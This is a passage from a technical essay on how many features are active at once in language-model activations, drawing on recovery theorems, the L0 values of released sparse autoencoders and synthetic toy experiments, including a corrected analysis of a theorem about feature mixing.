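The guarantees above cover the worst possible set of active features. For a typical set, suppose that the directions are random, k features are active with strength 1, and each feature's direction is its probe. An inactive feature should read 0. Instead it reads

⟨D_i, x⟩ = Σ_j ⟨D_i, D_j⟩

where j runs over the active features. This is the same noise of about √(k/d) as in Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's test of candidate directions: 0.29 for k = 200, and only 0.07 for k = 10. The size of the dictionary doesn't matter for a single reading.

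It does matter if all million readings have to be right at once. The largest of m normally distributed errors is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations, or 5.3 for a million. The largest false reading therefore reaches 1, the strength of a real feature, when

k = d/(2 ln m) ≈ 83

This estimate is still too high, because active features are noisy as well and the weakest will read well below 1. Li and colleagues prove a sharp threshold that accounts for both kinds of noise, d = k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))², which gives k = 36. The formula is exact only as k and m go to infinity, and the finite-size values they use in their calculations would put the limit nearer 50.

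The table compares decoders at d = 2,304 and m = 1,000,000. The *lasso* is a variant of basis pursuit that allows some reconstruction error in exchange for a smaller sum of absolute strengths.

| Decoder and requirement | Source | Condition | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, all errors below 1/2 with 99% probability | Vompa | k ≤ d/(8 ln(200m)) | 15 |
| Linear probes, threshold fixed at 1/2 | Li and colleagues | k < d/(8 ln m) | 20 |
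| Linear probes, best shared threshold | Li and colleagues | sharp threshold above | 36 |
| Lasso | Li and colleagues | k < d/(2 ln m) | 83 |
| Basis pursuit, no noise, nonnegative strengths | Li and colleagues | 2k ln(m/k) < d | 128 |

Vompa's figure is a guarantee that holds for any strengths up to 1, so it is conservative. The other rows describe roughly where decoding starts to fail. All of them depend on m only through a logarithm, so a dictionary ten times larger would lower the limits by less than a quarter.

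### Worst case or average case

In a random dictionary of a million features, each feature's direction has an inner product above 0.089 with about ten of the others. If only those ten features are active, the probe for the original feature reads about 0.93, even though that feature is absent. Ten features picked at random would typically give an error of 0.07. A worst-case theorem has to cover all of the roughly 10^53 ways to choose ten features out of a million, including the bad one.

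With k active features, the total error grows in proportion to k if the individual errors all point the same way, and in proportion to √k on average. Keeping the total below a fixed tolerance therefore requires a vector dimension d of order k² in the worst case and of order k on average, ignoring logarithms.

This also works when the directions aren't random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues fix the dictionary and let each feature be active independently. If the directions are spread evenly and overlap little, a linear readout with a bias and a ReLU finds the set of active features with high probability for k up to order d/log m. In the worst case, the limit for the same kind of readout is about √d. They calculate this worst-case limit exactly for equiangular tight frames, which are dictionaries in which all pairs overlap equally and as little as possible. At our sizes it would be 24, if such a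 frame exists.

Training reduces a model's average error on text, so it puts little pressure on the model to protect combinations of features that never occur. The average case therefore seems much closer to what a network needs, though it isn't an exact fit because features in language don't combine at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may lie in similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. This helps in ordinary text but could cause errors in text about Christmas in July. Training might also move features that often occur together further apart, so it isn't obvious whether a trained dictionary would tolerate more or fewer active features than a random one.

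How much error a network can tolerate also depends on how common a feature is. At k = 200 the noise is 0.29. For a feature that is active on one token in ten, a threshold of 1/2 gives the wrong answer on about 4.5% of tokens, which may be good enough. But if 200 of a million features are active at once, the average feature is active on one token in 5,000, and the same threshold would produce about 45,000 false positives per activation. Raising the threshold to 1 leaves about 340 false positives but misses half of the 200 active features. Raising it to 1.2 leaves about 24 but misses three-quarters. So at k = 200 a network may be able to read common features one at a time, but it can't reliably read a million rare ones.

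A model could also decode its features over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoding. A model that did this could hold more active features than any single linear step can recover, though Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

Vompa also trained SAEs with 32 active latents on activations from the language model Qwen3-4B. Replacing the activations with reconstructions from a standard TopK SAE raised the model's loss by 0.10, compared with 0.04 for an SAE that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Another iterative design did worse than TopK when it ran for 8 or 16 steps, so iteration alone doesn't explain the improvement.

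### Computing with many active features

A layer reads features and combines them into new ones, which also have to fit into a vector. Theorists usually study the simplest combination, the AND of two features that are either on or off.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer in which each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and fires only if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both "country" and "noun" gives a readout of their AND. Other active features sometimes activate the same neurons, which in the basic construction causes an error of order k²/√d, up to logarithms. This error stays small only if k is well below d^(1/4), or about 7. A more careful construction computes the ANDs of about m chosen pairs and reduces the error to about k/√d, which raises the limit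 on k to √d = 48. The error is k/√d rather than √(k/d) because k active inputs can produce on the order of k² active outputs.

With 200 active features, 19,900 pairs are active. If a layer wrote the AND of each of those pairs back into 2,304 dimensions along random directions, the noise in each reading would be about 2.9, nearly three times the signal. A network must therefore either keep the number of active features small or compute only a sparse selection of the possible combinations.

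For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce the noise between steps of computation. A network of width d can then emulate a circuit with m features per layer if d is of order m^(2/3)k², again up to logarithms, so m is about d^1.5/k³. With all constants set to 1 and the logarithms dropped, m is about 110,000 for k = 1 and about 110 for k = 10. The construction stores more features than dimensions only when k is below d^(1/6), or about 3.6.

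Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on m, the number of features a layer can compute, rather than on k, the number active at once. To be able to compute any chosen list of m ANDs, a layer needs enough parameters to specify the list, which takes on the order of m log m bits. A layer with d neurons has about d² weights, so at a fixed number of bits per weight it can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. For d = 2,304 this is about 690,000 if the constant is 1. The limit applies even when only two inputs are active at a time.

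Their own construction comes close to this limit when k is constant. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that it does so by thresholding after each stage, which removes the noise before it builds up. For general k, the requirement rises by a factor of order k2^k log m. The k2^k part is 10,240 at k = 10 and about 21 million at k = 20.

These constructions show what is possible, but a network might handle larger k in some other way. Li and colleagues give a sharper answer for one case, a single layer that reads every pairwise AND from a random dictionary, with a separate output unit for each pair. If all units share the same weights and the best common bias, every output can be correct only if d is at least about k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))². At our sizes that allows 15 active features, while the same kind of formula allows 36 when features are read individually. The shared bias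 must separate the two weakest active features from the strongest active feature paired with the strongest false reading, so the noise in active features counts three times.

All of this theory assumes that features are sparse. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks is sparse.

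## What trained sparse autoencoders report

Companies and academic groups have released thousands of SAEs for language models, each with its own L0. Trainers choose L0, so these values don't measure k, the number of active features. Any evidence about k is more likely to come from how the reconstruction error changes as L0 grows.

### Released SAEs and their L0

Gao and colleagues' largest TopK SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million latents. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's d, so outsiders can't compare the K of the GPT-4 SAEs with √d. The same problem affects *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes three SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. An L1 penalty kept the average L0 below 300 in all three.

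Google's Gemma 2 models are easier to study because Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 2,000 JumpReLU SAEs covering every layer of the 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B model. They trained several SAEs for each layer and width, with different values of the penalty λ. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at a width of about a million latents, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository on Hugging Face lists six SAEs trained on the same activations, with L0 values of 19, 26, 58, 73, 107 and 207. For layer 2 at a width of 16,384, the L0 values in the same repository range from 13 to 304.

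Most users want one SAE per layer, so the release labels one as "canonical", in practice the one whose L0 is closest to 100. The label only marks a convenient default. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, the page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-1m* shows the SAE with an L0 of 107. For the same layer at a width of 16,384, the site shows one with an L0 of 82.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) set K to 50 for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. *ReSAE* (2026) used BatchTopK with K = 160 for Gemma 2 9B and K values of 40, 80, 160 and 320 for Pythia-1.4B.

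Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second suite in December 2025, for the Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replaced the usual penalty with one that pulls L0 toward a chosen target L*:

λ · (2/L*) · (L0 − L*)²

Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs on every layer with target L0s of 10 and 100, and a wider range of SAEs on four layers of each model with targets of 10, 50 and 150. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people, which is within an older rule of thumb of 20 to 100.

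| Model | Source | Layer | d | Width | L0 | L0/√d | How L0 was set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Gao and colleagues | 8 | 768 | up to 131,072 | up to 512 | up to 18.5 | directly |
| GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues | 5/6 of the way through | unpublished | up to 16 million | 32–512 | unknown | directly |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | middle | unpublished | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 | unknown | penalty |
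| Gemma 2 2B | Lieberum and colleagues | 2 | 2,304 | 16,384 | 13–304 | 0.3–6.3 | penalty |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lieberum and colleagues | 12 | 2,304 | 1 million | 19–207 | 0.4–4.3 | penalty |
| Gemma 2 2B, defaults | Neuronpedia | 12 | 2,304 | 16,384 and 1 million | 82 and 107 | 1.7 and 2.2 | picked for convenience |
| Gemma 2 9B, one value of λ | Lieberum and colleagues | 20 | 3,584 | 16,384–524,288 | about 50 | 0.8 | penalty |
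| Llama 3.1 8B | He and colleagues | all | 4,096 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 50 | 0.8 | directly |
| Pythia-1.4B | *ReSAE* | 0, 6, 12, 18 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 40–320 | 0.9–7.1 | directly |
| Gemma 2 9B | *ReSAE* | several, 2–26 | 3,584 | 65,536 | 160 | 2.7 | directly |
| Gemma 3 270M | McDougall and colleagues | all | 640 | 16,000–1 million | 10–150 | 0.4–5.9 | penalty with a target |
| Gemma 3 27B | McDougall and colleagues | all | 5,376 | 16,000–1 million | 10–150 | 0.1–2.0 | penalty with a target |

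The two Gemma 3 rows show most clearly why these numbers can't serve as measurements. McDougall and colleagues used the same L0 targets for all five model sizes, although d is more than eight times larger in the biggest model than in the smallest. L0/√d therefore falls by a factor of almost three from the smallest model to the largest, and we can't use this drop to infer anything about how the two models represent text.

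Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed SAEs with a listed L0 that appear both on Neuronpedia and in SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs. Most had an L0 below 100, which they consider too low. The survey counts each SAE separately, so a suite with one for every layer has far more weight than a single-layer project. Since Neuronpedia shows only some of the available SAEs for each layer, the survey probably reflects which SAEs people use more than which ones exist.

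Even trainers who aim for a particular L0 may miss it. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base. These relatives of SAEs predict each MLP's output from latents at that layer and earlier ones. With the *Gemma Scope 2* penalty, L0 stalled above its target, at 452 latents across the model's 36 layers, because the penalty fades as L0 approaches the target. A BatchTopK version fell short instead, using 360 latents during training but only 289 afterwards, when fixed thresholds replaced the comparison within a batch.

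Differences in how trainers control sparsity also make it harder to compare models. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for instance, applies existing SAEs to every layer of a GPT, a Gemma and a Llama model, and these SAEs use different sparsity mechanisms. If one model had more active latents than another, the difference could easily be due to the SAEs.

### Sparsity-reconstruction curves

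A sparsity-reconstruction curve, which compares SAEs of one width trained at different L0, at least contains some information that the trainer didn't choose.

There are two common measures of error. The *fraction of variance unexplained* is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. The *delta loss* is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream left about as much variance unexplained as SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, but had consistently higher delta loss. This is probably because every later layer reads from the residual stream, so a small error there can affect all of them. An SAE may therefore need many more latents to reach an acceptable error by one measure than by the other.

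Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs. With w for the width of the SAE, the fraction of variance unexplained is

L(w, K) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln w − 0.042 ln K ln w) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second does not depend on w, and they call it the irreducible loss. At a width of 131,072, the formula gives these values:

| K | Error that shrinks with width | Irreducible error | Total |
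|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 64 | 0.187 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 256 | 0.135 | 0.167 | 0.302 |
| 512 | 0.115 | 0.157 | 0.272 |

Each doubling of K, from the first to the last, cuts the total error by about 10%. The gains continue at this rate past K = 128, although we might expect them to stop somewhere after that point if GPT-4 had about 100 active features per activation.

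But this is weak evidence against a true L0 in that range. At a fixed width, the formula is a sum of two power laws in K, so it is smooth regardless of the data. A bend could appear only as a mismatch between the formula and the measured points. The five values of K, each double the last, could also be too far apart to reveal a bend. And the formula holds only for small K, because reconstruction becomes trivial as K approaches d.

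The formula also implies that a wider SAE can reach the same error with fewer active latents. An SAE with 32 active latents should match the error of one with 64 if it is about four times as wide. So even if we agreed on an acceptable error, we couldn't determine the number of active features without knowing the right width.

Gao and colleagues did not at first expect an irreducible term. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise that is much harder to model. Noise would explain a bend in their power law of error against *width*, but a bend in that curve doesn't identify a value of k.

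I doubt the estimate of the irreducible error is solid enough for us to treat that error as the noise in the sparse model. Doing so would be useful because we could then ask how many features it takes to explain the rest.

 

Gao and colleagues separately fit error against training compute and found a floor of 0.09. The joint formula would reach 0.09 only with K in the hundreds of thousands, which is surely far more than the number of dimensions in GPT-4. The irreducible term also can't be truly irreducible, since an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation with one latent.

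Gao and colleagues held K at 32 and found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error. This doesn't measure k, but it could mean that larger models have more features active at once. It could also just mean that they have more features in total.

Zhuo and colleagues compared layers by first giving each one 10 latents. The unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then let training divide the same total freely among the layers, and most of the middle layers received 12 to 14 latents, while the last layer received fewer than one. The middle layers may well have more active features, or features that are harder to learn. The last layer's low number is less informative because latents from earlier layers help reconstruct its output.

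### Why the true L0 doesn't show up as a bend

In an ideal case, the number of active features could be read off the curve. Suppose every activation has exactly 100 active features of equal strength, their directions are perpendicular, and the SAE has the right dictionary. Each additional latent then removes 1% of the variance, so the error falls in a straight line to zero at K = 100. With some noise, the error would level off above zero, but the corner would still be at K = 100.

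Lieberum and colleagues published curves for many layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B but did not mention any such corner. A corner might be invisible for several reasons even if the sparse model is right.

Features probably differ a lot in strength. If a few are strong and many are weak, the error falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, with no obvious point where the features end and the noise begins. A 10% drop per doubling of K is roughly what we would see if the squared strength of the j-th strongest feature were proportional to j^(−1.15). The 200th feature would then still contribute 45% as much variance as the 100th. This is only a loose reading of the curve, since each SAE learns its own dictionary.

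Lieberum and colleagues also estimated how much each active latent affects the model's prediction of the next token. The effect was more spread out across latents when more of them were active, most of all in the residual stream. This also fits a long tail of weaker features better than a fixed set of important ones, but the result would look similar if the extra latents were fragments of features that a sparser SAE had represented with single latents.

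The number of active features, k, also varies between tokens. If k were spread evenly between 50 and 150, the corner at 100 would become a gentle curve over that range.

The size of the dictionary also affects the count. If a model has a million features, an SAE with 16,384 latents has room for fewer than 2% of them. The rest stay in the error however large K is, unless the SAE approximates them with latents for other features. A very wide SAE can also miscount, by learning common combinations of features as single latents. One latent for "North American country" could replace "country" and "North America", which lowers the number of latents needed for "Canada" from four to three. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty encourages wide SAEs to do this.

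Finally, SAEs trained with different values of K learn different dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that a correct dictionary can have a higher error than an incorrect one when L0 is too low, so the SAE with the lowest curve may not have the right features.

Measures other than reconstruction sometimes get worse as K grows. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents of their GPT-2 Small SAEs could predict 61 known properties of text, such as sentiment. The results improved with K at first but had declined by K = 512. But 512 is two-thirds of d for that model, so the result mostly rules out values of K that few people would have proposed.

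### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's L0 counts only the latents used in the reconstruction, so it misses any features in the reconstruction error, which is often large. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports results for released SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The SAE for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B explained 70% of the variance, and the one for Llama 3.1 8B explained 59%.

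Models use the part of the activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The effect can look milder in smaller models. According to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, the default SAE for layer 12 raises the loss of Gemma 2 2B from 2.94 to 3.05. Some researchers avoid the problem by editing the original activation instead of replacing it. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, for example, subtracts selected latents from the original activation, which leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

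How much this biases the count depends on what the error consists of. Suppose that 100 active latents explain 75% of the variance, in equal shares and along perpendicular directions. If the remaining 25% is noise, the count of 100 is right. If it consists of features half as strong as the others, each contributes a quarter as much variance, so there are about 133 more features and the true count is about 233.

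In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) studied what the error contains by fitting a linear map from the original activation to the SAE's error. The map predicted about half of the error. Features that the SAE hasn't learned yet would produce error of this kind, because a linear map can pick out a direction that the SAE ignores, so the predictable half should shrink as SAEs get wider.

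The other half, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant as SAE width increased. It seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, and SAEs trained on it did worse than those trained on the predictable half. Yet it accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions, so it can't all be irrelevant noise. It may come partly from concepts that aren't stored as single directions, which a count of active features wouldn't include.

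The error also varies with token position and the type of text. Lieberum and colleagues found that it is close to zero on the first token or so, rises quickly over the next few, and then levels off. Across types of text, their SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a collection of parliamentary proceedings in many languages. They suspect this is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English. Features specific to other languages would then be missing from the dictionary, and an SAE would undercount the active features in text in those languages.

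### Errors from the encoder

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE may activate the wrong latents. Full sparse coding searches for the set of directions that best explains the whole activation, which an SAE's single-step encoder can't do. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that such an encoder cannot always recover the correct sparse code, even when a better method could. They call the difference the *amortisation gap*.

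The random dictionary from the previous section illustrates how large this gap could be. If 200 of its million features were active at equal strength, and the encoder used the feature directions themselves and kept the 200 largest readings, only about 80 of those would belong to active features. L0 would equal the true number of active features, but the other 120 or so latents would be false positives. A trained encoder can probably do better.

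The gap can bias a count in either direction. If we count the latents needed to reach a given error, the result is too high because a weak encoder activates some latents for absent features. If we raise the threshold to keep out false positives, the encoder misses weak features and the count is too low.

Results differ on how much the encoder matters in real models. O'Neill and colleagues found that more powerful encoders recovered sparse codes much better on synthetic data and produced more interpretable latents on language models. Engels and colleagues kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a search procedure called gradient pursuit, which barely reduced the nonlinear error. Vompa's iterative SAE, by contrast, more than halved the increase in the model's loss. This may be because Vompa trained the dictionary together with the better encoder, while Engels and colleagues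 used a dictionary that had already adapted to a weak one. If so, swapping the encoder after training would understate the benefit of a better encoder.

A simpler test also shows how much L0 depends on the encoder. Lieberum and colleagues took SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, applied them to the chat version, and rescaled its activations to match the average length of the base model's. L0 fell, while the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction worsened very slightly. Multiplying an activation by a constant can't change which features are in it, so the drop in L0 came entirely from the SAEs' fixed thresholds.

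## Experiments on synthetic data where the true number is known

In a synthetic experiment, the experimenter chooses a dictionary D, draws a sparse vector f for each sample, computes x = Df and trains an SAE on x alone. Because D and f are known, the experimenter can compare the SAE's latents with D and see what happens when the SAE's L0 differs from the true L0. Nobody can make this comparison for a real model, because its features are only a hypothesis.

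### An early test with 512 features

Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, describes an early experiment. The team drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as features and activated an average of 5 per sample, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and their firing probabilities were correlated. This is an easy case by the standards of the recovery theorems, since an average of 5 active features is less than a third of √256 = 16.

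Sharkey and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and scored them by *mean max cosine similarity*, which is the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest decoder direction, averaged over features. The SAEs recovered the features when the penalty coefficient λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. A weaker penalty left too many latents active, and a stronger one left too few. They considered this tenfold range wide, but on a real model one would have to find it without the score, which requires knowing the true features. Reconstruction error can't replace the score, because it is also low when the penalty is too weak.

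SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as features also recovered nearly all the features. Larger SAEs needed a larger λ, at least partly because the team had divided the penalty by the number of latents, so the same λ gave a weaker penalty in a larger SAE. Sharkey later called this choice a mistake.

They also looked for signs of a good setting that don't require knowing the true features. One was the number of dead latents, which never fire. On the toy data, these appeared when the SAE had too many latents or the penalty was too strong. The largest SAE with the strongest penalty and no dead latents had 512 latents and a λ of 0.177, so this sign indicated the right answer. Another was agreement between SAEs of different sizes, because SAEs that have found the true features should have similar directions.

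These signs were much less clear on a real model. The team trained SAEs on the MLP activations, 1,024 numbers each, of a small six-layer language model. Even an SAE with 102,400 latents had no dead ones. By the reasoning used on the toy data, that would mean more than 100,000 features, or about 100 per dimension. But SAEs of different sizes mostly learned different directions, with an average best cosine of at most about 0.4, so it isn't clear that any of them had found the features. The team called the evidence very weak. Sharkey later regretted giving a number at all, and suspected that the SAEs needed more training. For the language model, the experiment estimated only m, the size of the dictionary, and not k, the number of features active at once.

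In early 2023 the same team tried to bring the toy-data and language-model results closer together by changing both setups. Slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge in *Minor sparse coding update* describe toy data with eight times as many features as dimensions, and a language model with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. According to *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023), the two sets of results then looked much more alike, and very tentatively suggested 512 to 1,024 features in one layer. Others reproduced the original toy result and published their code with *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023).

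### When L0 is too low or too high

An L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used BatchTopK SAEs, for which they could set L0 exactly, even to a fraction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest toy model has 5 perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They then started another SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up some of feature 0 but none of each other's features. When the correlation was −0.4, these latents picked up a negative amount of feature 0.

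The mixing grew stronger as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features. When the feature directions overlapped slightly, as in superposition, even an L0 of 1.8 distorted the latents too much to study, so the experiment used 1.9 instead. In this toy model, then, a shortfall of 5–10% visibly distorted the latents. But with only five features, losing even a fifth of a latent per sample is a large loss, and it would be rash to apply the same percentage to a language model.

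The larger toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations. The most common feature is active on 34.5% of samples and the rarest on 5%. The stated true L0 is 11, but all 50 probabilities add up to about 9.9. The paper's figure for the 25 most common features, 7.6, also exceeds the sum of their probabilities by the same proportion, so the printed probabilities are probably too low and the L0 of 11 is probably right.

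At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all 50 features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for common features were the worst. At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. When L0 is too high, an SAE can use two latents where one would do, so several dictionaries reconstruct the data about equally well and the training objective does little to favor the correct one. When L0 is too low, the objective favors an incorrect dictionary.

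### The correct dictionary loses on reconstruction

To show this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the 50 true features and limited its L0 to 5. On 100,000 samples, its mean squared error was 4.88. The trained SAE, which was free to learn the wrong features, had an error of 2.73. It also had a lower error at other values of L0 below 11.

This is a serious problem for comparing SAEs by their sparsity-reconstruction curves. Suppose someone invented a training method that always found the true features. If researchers tested it at too low an L0, its curve would look worse than those of existing methods, and they would probably reject it.

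A two-feature example from the same paper can be checked by hand. Call the features "country" and "North America", and suppose their directions are perpendicular and their strengths are always 1. On 40% of samples only "country" is active, on another 40% both are, and on 20% neither is. The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE can use only one latent per sample.

If the first latent is exactly "country", it reconstructs the "country" samples perfectly. On samples with both features it misses "North America", for a squared error of 1. The expected loss is

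0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Now tilt the first latent so that it points along 0.6 × "country" + 0.4 × "North America", rescaled to length 1. It now makes an error of 0.308 on the "country" samples but only 0.077 on samples with both, so the expected loss is

0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154

The mixed latent has less than half the loss. Its loss is close to 0.153, the lowest that tilting the first latent can achieve. But this calculation keeps the second latent fixed at "North America". If the second latent can change too, the loss can drop to zero, with one latent for "country" and another for "country" plus "North America". Every sample then needs at most one latent, and the reconstruction is perfect, but the SAE has no latent for "North America" by itself.

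### Theorem F.2, and why it gets the sign wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generalize the example in their Theorem F.2. It covers any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with one latent for each. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and there are no biases. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent i slightly toward feature j, so that its direction becomes

W_i = (D_i + εD_j)/√(1 + ε²)

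Let A be the event that latent i is on and feature j is active, but latent j doesn't make the top K. The SAE then misses feature j completely, for an error of f_j². With the tilt, the error becomes (f_j − εf_i)²/(1 + ε²), which at first falls at a rate of 2f_i f_j. On all other samples the tilt costs only an amount of order ε², which is negligible for small ε. The derivative of the expected loss L at ε = 0 is therefore

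dL/dε = −2 P(A) E[f_i f_j | A]

This is negative whenever A can happen, so the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, and gradient descent will leave it. A can happen for some pair of features whenever a sample has more than K active features. For a TopK SAE, this occurs even when K equals the true L0, because L0 is an average and some samples have more active features than that.

However, the theorem fits the experiments less well than it seems to. It requires only that two features sometimes occur together. Because strengths are positive, the derivative is negative for every such pair, so each latent should pick up a *positive* amount of the other feature, whatever their correlation. But in the five-feature toy model, there was no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the correlation determines the sign of E[f_i f_j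 | A], but an average of products of positive numbers can't be negative.

The missing piece seems to be the decoder bias, the constant offset b that an SAE adds to every reconstruction. The SAEs in the experiments have one, while the SAE in the theorem doesn't. Let β_j be the amount of feature j in the offset. The best value for β_j is the average strength of feature j over samples where latent j is off, counting samples without the feature as zero. Repeating the derivation with this offset gives

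dL/dε = −2 P(B) E[(f_i − β_i)(f_j − β_j) | B]

where B is the event that latent i is on and latent j is off, whether or not feature j is active. The factor f_j − β_j is large and positive when the SAE misses an active feature, and slightly negative when the feature is absent. If latent i carries no information about feature j, these cases cancel exactly, because β_j is their average. If the features are positively correlated, the missed cases outweigh the others and the derivative is negative. If they are negatively correlated, it is positive.

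For the five-feature toy, we can put in numbers. Assume that all strengths are close to 1 and that an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 misses a random tenth of the active features. Then β_j is about 0.06, and the derivatives are:

| Correlation | Without bias | With bias | Mixing in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.012 | +0.025 | negative |
| 0 | −0.029 | 0 | none |
| +0.4 | −0.046 | −0.025 | positive |

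A negative derivative means that the latent gains a positive amount of the other feature, so only the version with a bias predicts the right sign in all three rows. The calculation covers only the first step away from the correct dictionary. It assumes that the encoder and decoder share their directions and that the cutoff is the same for all samples, as in BatchTopK. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is kept depends on the other features in the same sample, so even independent features would probably mix a little.

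The correction narrows the theorem, but it may not matter much for language, where few pairs of features are likely to be exactly uncorrelated. Negative correlations are especially common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

The bias also explains part of the gap between 2.73 and 4.88. The hand-built SAE had no bias, so it did not compensate for the roughly six active features it left out of each sample. By a rough calculation, the best bias would reduce its error from 4.88 to a little over 4. Most of the trained SAE's advantage therefore comes from its wrong directions.

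### The starting point, the penalty and the width

Starting training with too low an L0 can leave errors in an SAE that remain after the L0 is corrected. In one run on the 50-feature toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 2, raised it steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and held it there for another 5,000. Many latents were still wrong at the end. When they started at 20 and came down to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. Someone who doesn't know the true L0 would therefore do better to approach it from above, although 5,000 steps is a short time and a longer run might have corrected more latents.

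Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs with many values of the penalty λ. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ, although they had expected it to fall steadily as λ rose. This behavior could be even more useful. Sharkey and colleagues had seen something similar in 2022, when their reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over a range of λ and then jumped.

A plateau makes sense on data like these because dropping a latent for a feature that is present adds roughly the square of the feature's strength to the error, while adding a latent beyond the true features reduces the error very little. Any penalty between those two amounts gives about the same L0. If a real model had such a plateau, it would be good evidence about k. But the plateau depends on a gap between the weakest real features and the noise. The curves for GPT-4 seem to fit a long tail of weaker and weaker features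 better. With such a tail, each increase in λ would remove a few more features, and L0 would fall smoothly.

The best L0 also depends on how many latents the SAE has. With 25 latents for the 50 features, an SAE does best by learning the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are active in an average sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, though they still contained some of the features that had no latent of their own. So if an SAE is too narrow, even a perfect method for finding its best L0 would underestimate the true number of active features. Probably all SAEs for language models are too narrow, so estimates based on them are better read as lower bounds.

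### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

On a real model we can't compare latents with true features, but we can compare them with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the *decoder pairwise cosine similarity*, or c_dec, which is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions. For an SAE with w latents,

c_dec = 2/(w(w − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} |cos(W_i, W_j)|

Mixing raises c_dec because many latents tend to pick up the same feature. If latents i and j have components γ_i and γ_j along a common feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is γ_i γ_j instead of zero. Taking the absolute value means negative mixing counts too.

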